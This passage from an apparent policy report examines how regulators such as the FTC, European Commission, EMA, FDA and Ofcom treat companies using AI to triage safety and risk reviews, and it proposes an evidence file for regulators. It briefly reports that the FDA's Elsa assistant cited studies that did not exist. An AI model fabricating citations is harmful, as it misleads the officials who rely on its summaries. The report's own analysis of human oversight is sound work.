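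The FTC's cases about other AI systems suggest what it might ask. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without testing its accuracy or tracking how often it flagged the wrong person. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, though tests had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. Neither case concerned an internal review, but in both the FTC cared whether the company had evidence that its system worked.

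The European Commission has enforced the duty to assess risks before launch, apparently without saying whether software may assess them. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. If an AI had cleared the rewards as low-risk, TikTok would have needed to show that the clearance contained a diligent analysis of addiction, because a score alone would have left it in much the same position as having no assessment.

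The independent auditors who examine large platforms each year may assess automated review before the Commission does. They give a positive or negative opinion on whether the platform met each duty, and platforms must publish the reports after removing confidential material. An auditor who finds that software cleared a major feature will have to decide whether the platform identified its risks "diligently". Companies would learn from even one published opinion on this, although the Commission could disagree with it.

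In their 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities let someone inside or outside an organisation carry out its impact assessment, provided that the organisation remains accountable. France's authority also offers free software that guides people through the process. Neither the guidelines nor the software amounts to approval of an assessment that a language model drafts and nobody questions, because the authorities had consultants in mind and the software asks questions without supplying the answers. The UK's ICO has been strict about what counts as human involvement, but only for decisions about individuals.

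It is hard to find a regulator that has refused outright to accept automated review. Lawmakers who have required a person to decide, as California did for denials of medical care, were protecting individual patients from automated decisions about them. Companies should not treat a regulator's silence as permission, because the regulator can still object once something goes wrong.

### Written conditions for drug side-effect reports

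Drug safety is further along. Companies that sell medicines must collect reports of suspected side effects, judge how serious each one is and pass them to regulators. In the EU, a company has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one. Software that sorts these reports is therefore doing triage, and if it labels a liver failure "not serious", the regulator may hear about it 75 days late. This mistake is easier to recover from than a wrongly cleared product, because the report still reaches the regulator.

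In a 2024 paper on AI, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) allows companies to use models to classify reports and score their severity, including models that keep learning from new cases. Each company must validate its model, monitor and document the model's performance, and include it in the safety system that inspectors examine.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. Under the guidance, a company first defines the exact question the model will help answer. It then rates the risk of using the model by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs.

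One of the FDA's examples closely resembles risk triage. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so people in a trial normally stay in hospital for a day after taking it. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead. The FDA rates this use as high-risk because the model's output alone would determine who leaves, and a participant it wrongly cleared could have the reaction away from medical help. Under this approach, a company can't call its triage model low-risk because most of the cases it clears are harmless.

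The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, whose working group included regulators and drug companies, published a report on AI in side-effect monitoring in December 2025. It recommends human oversight in proportion to the risk and testing on data that resemble real use. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA issued ten joint principles for AI across a medicine's life, including after it goes on sale. One principle is that companies should assess the performance of the whole system, including how people interact with the AI. This matters for triage because if a model flags 95% of harms and reviewers catch 80% of those, the whole system catches only 76%.

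These documents are mostly nonbinding guidance, and they don't set a minimum sensitivity. Drug companies also have the advantage of large numbers of past reports that experts have already classified, and their regulators keep databases that cover many companies. Online safety and privacy regulators could still copy this arrangement, in which the company may automate the task but must treat the model as part of what the regulator inspects.

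### Regulators that use AI themselves

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. The agency said Elsa could summarise side-effect reports, compare drug labels, speed up reviews of trial plans and help choose which sites to inspect. The following month, CNN reported that employees had found it citing studies that did not exist. Ofcom is also using AI to streamline its work, and published its approach on 6 June 2025, the same day as the campaigners' letter (Ofcom, 2025).

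A company can cite a regulator's own use of AI to answer the objection that AI has no place in safety work, but not to justify clearing cases that no one has read. An FDA reviewer who uses Elsa, the agency's AI tool, to summarise a file still has the file, and the agency still has to justify its decision. The FDA's example therefore supports using AI to assist someone who reads the case.

Regulators' use of AI may be a reason for companies to keep more people involved. If a company drafts its assessment with a language model and the regulator summarises it with a similar one, both may overlook the same harm. Regulators will be more tempted to rely on AI summaries because AI lets companies produce long, polished documents with little effort. Ofcom's staff already had more than 10,000 pages to read in the first year.

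### Approve first, inspect later or forbid

A regulator could require a company to get approval before clearing cases automatically. The company would then have to produce its evidence while people were still reviewing every case, which is when a paired trial takes the least extra work. It would also learn the regulator's decision before it cut its reviewers.

The main objection is that the regulator may not be able to keep up. European data protection authorities have up to 14 weeks to respond when an organisation consults them about a single high-risk project, so a regulator would have to approve the triage system rather than individual products. Even then, a company may change its model every few months. The FDA has dealt with this in medical devices by approving a plan for future changes along with the device, so that an update within the plan needs no new application. A regulator may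 also be slow to admit that it was wrong to approve a system. The regulator's approval of the 737 MAX gave little protection because officials had seen only fragments of the safety case.

Most regulators instead inspect after the fact. This costs less, lets companies adopt better tools without waiting, and lets the regulator judge real results. Snapchat's revised assessment shows this approach can work.

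Enforcement can also be slow. Snap's first assessment was due in March 2025, and Snapchat operated for more than eight months after that before Snap supplied one that satisfied Ofcom. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025) complained that Meta's chatbot guidelines, which the company later called a mistake, stayed in force for several weeks after the July deadline for assessing risks to children, until the press exposed them. Large companies can fight back in court. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair told MPs in October 2026 that Meta had sued the regulator three times. The chair also said that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, as one of two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

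Inspectors would also struggle to find misses by reading a few files, so finding none would be weak evidence that there are few. If the system left 40 misses among the invented company's 18,000 cleared cases, a regulator who picked 100 of those cases at random would have only about a 20% chance of seeing even one miss. If the company had instead chosen cases for human review at random and left 180 misses, the chance would still be only 63%.

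A regulator with few staff can learn more by checking the company's own audit. It can re-review some of the cases the auditors passed to see how often they overlook a harm. It can also write its own test cases and submit them through a product team without telling the people who run the AI. These cases could include harms that the company's planted cases leave out.

The third option is to ban automation for some kinds of case. A ban needs no statistics, and a company can't get round it by adjusting a threshold. It suits harms so grave that nobody would accept discovering them only after the automated review had missed them. It also suits small categories, where an audit would have to cover most of the cases anyway.

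The ban's scope is hard to define. Under the campaigners' wording, it would depend largely on what "predominantly" means. If a model drafts 30 pages and an expert spends two days testing the product, rewrites three pages and raises the rating from low to high, the model has written most of the text but the expert has made the judgement. A ban on AI drafting would lose the suggestions that helped people find more risks in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and could lead to nominal sign-offs like those reported at Cigna.

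A better ban would allow AI drafting but forbid a system to clear certain cases without a full human review. Regulators could define these cases the same way a company defines its mandatory triggers. The remaining objection is that a future AI might do these reviews better than people. A regulator can address it by reviewing the list of cases every year or two and removing a category when a trial shows that automation catches at least as many harms as human reviewers do.

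These options suit different parts of the problem. Companies should need approval before they let AI clear reviews that no person reads, because that removes the chance to catch a mistake before launch. Inspection is enough when AI only assists, such as by drafting reviews that a person then reads. The ban should cover a short list of grave harms.

### A file to submit

A company can assemble its evidence before it starts clearing cases, without waiting for its regulator to choose. It can send the file to the regulator, or to the outside assessor if an order requires one. The figures below are for the invented company.

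| Part of the file | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The legal duties and kinds of case covered, the mandatory triggers, and everything the system does not score | Changes to the photo app, except any that involve children or health data |
| Evidence of sensitivity | Results from cases that people reviewed in full without seeing the AI's rating, with intervals and separate figures for each kind of harm | People found 160 serious harms, of which the AI would have cleared 8; sensitivity 95% (about 90% to 98%) |
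| Threshold and reason | The threshold, the costs and losses behind it, and what reviewers found just below it | Escalate at a 0.25% chance of serious harm, based on $2,000 a review, a $1 million loss and an 80% catch rate |
| Human roles | Who reads what, for how long, with what power to stop a launch, and how well they do on test cases | Ten hours per escalated case; reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted harms |
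| Audit results | The sample size, how the company drew it, every confirmed miss and what caused it | One miss in 1,300 cleared cases, which suggests about 14 in 18,000 (1 to about 75) |
| Change control | Who can change the model, rules or threshold, what they must test first, and when the regulator will hear about it | No new model version without a retest; notice to the regulator before any higher threshold |
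| Accountable person | A name, a position, the power to switch the system off, and a signed statement | The chief privacy officer |

The audit row will be empty at first because the system has not yet cleared any cases. The company can start with results from a trial period in which people still review every case, then add audit results each quarter.

The file should include some complete cases as well as totals. According to Resolver, Ofcom judges a record by whether someone outside the process could understand how the provider reached each conclusion. The company could attach every miss it knows about and 20 cleared cases, each with the form, the AI's reasoning and the final product. Picking the 20 at random would keep the company from showing the regulator only its best work.

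Companies will be reluctant to report misses because a regulator could use them as evidence of a breach. This fear is reasonable, but regulators could reduce it by promising to be more lenient about misses that a company finds and corrects than about ones it hides. A file that reports no misses is likely to make an experienced inspector suspicious, unless the audit was very small. U.S. Bank's test results did it far more damage because it had stopped testing and kept the alert caps.

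The company should use the covering letter to ask a specific question, such as "Do you object to our clearing changes in these categories without a full human review?", because a request for general views on AI will get a general reply. If the regulator answers by telephone or at a conference, the company should write to confirm what it understood. If the regulator doesn't answer, the company may decide to go ahead, but it should record that it received no reply and never describe the system as approved.

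The accountable person should sign last, after reading the audit and questioning the people who ran it. A useful statement is specific: "I believe this system leaves between 1 and 75 serious harms a year among the cases it clears, I have seen the one we found, and I accept this risk for the reasons given." If the accountable person refuses to sign, the company has a good reason to keep people reading the cases.
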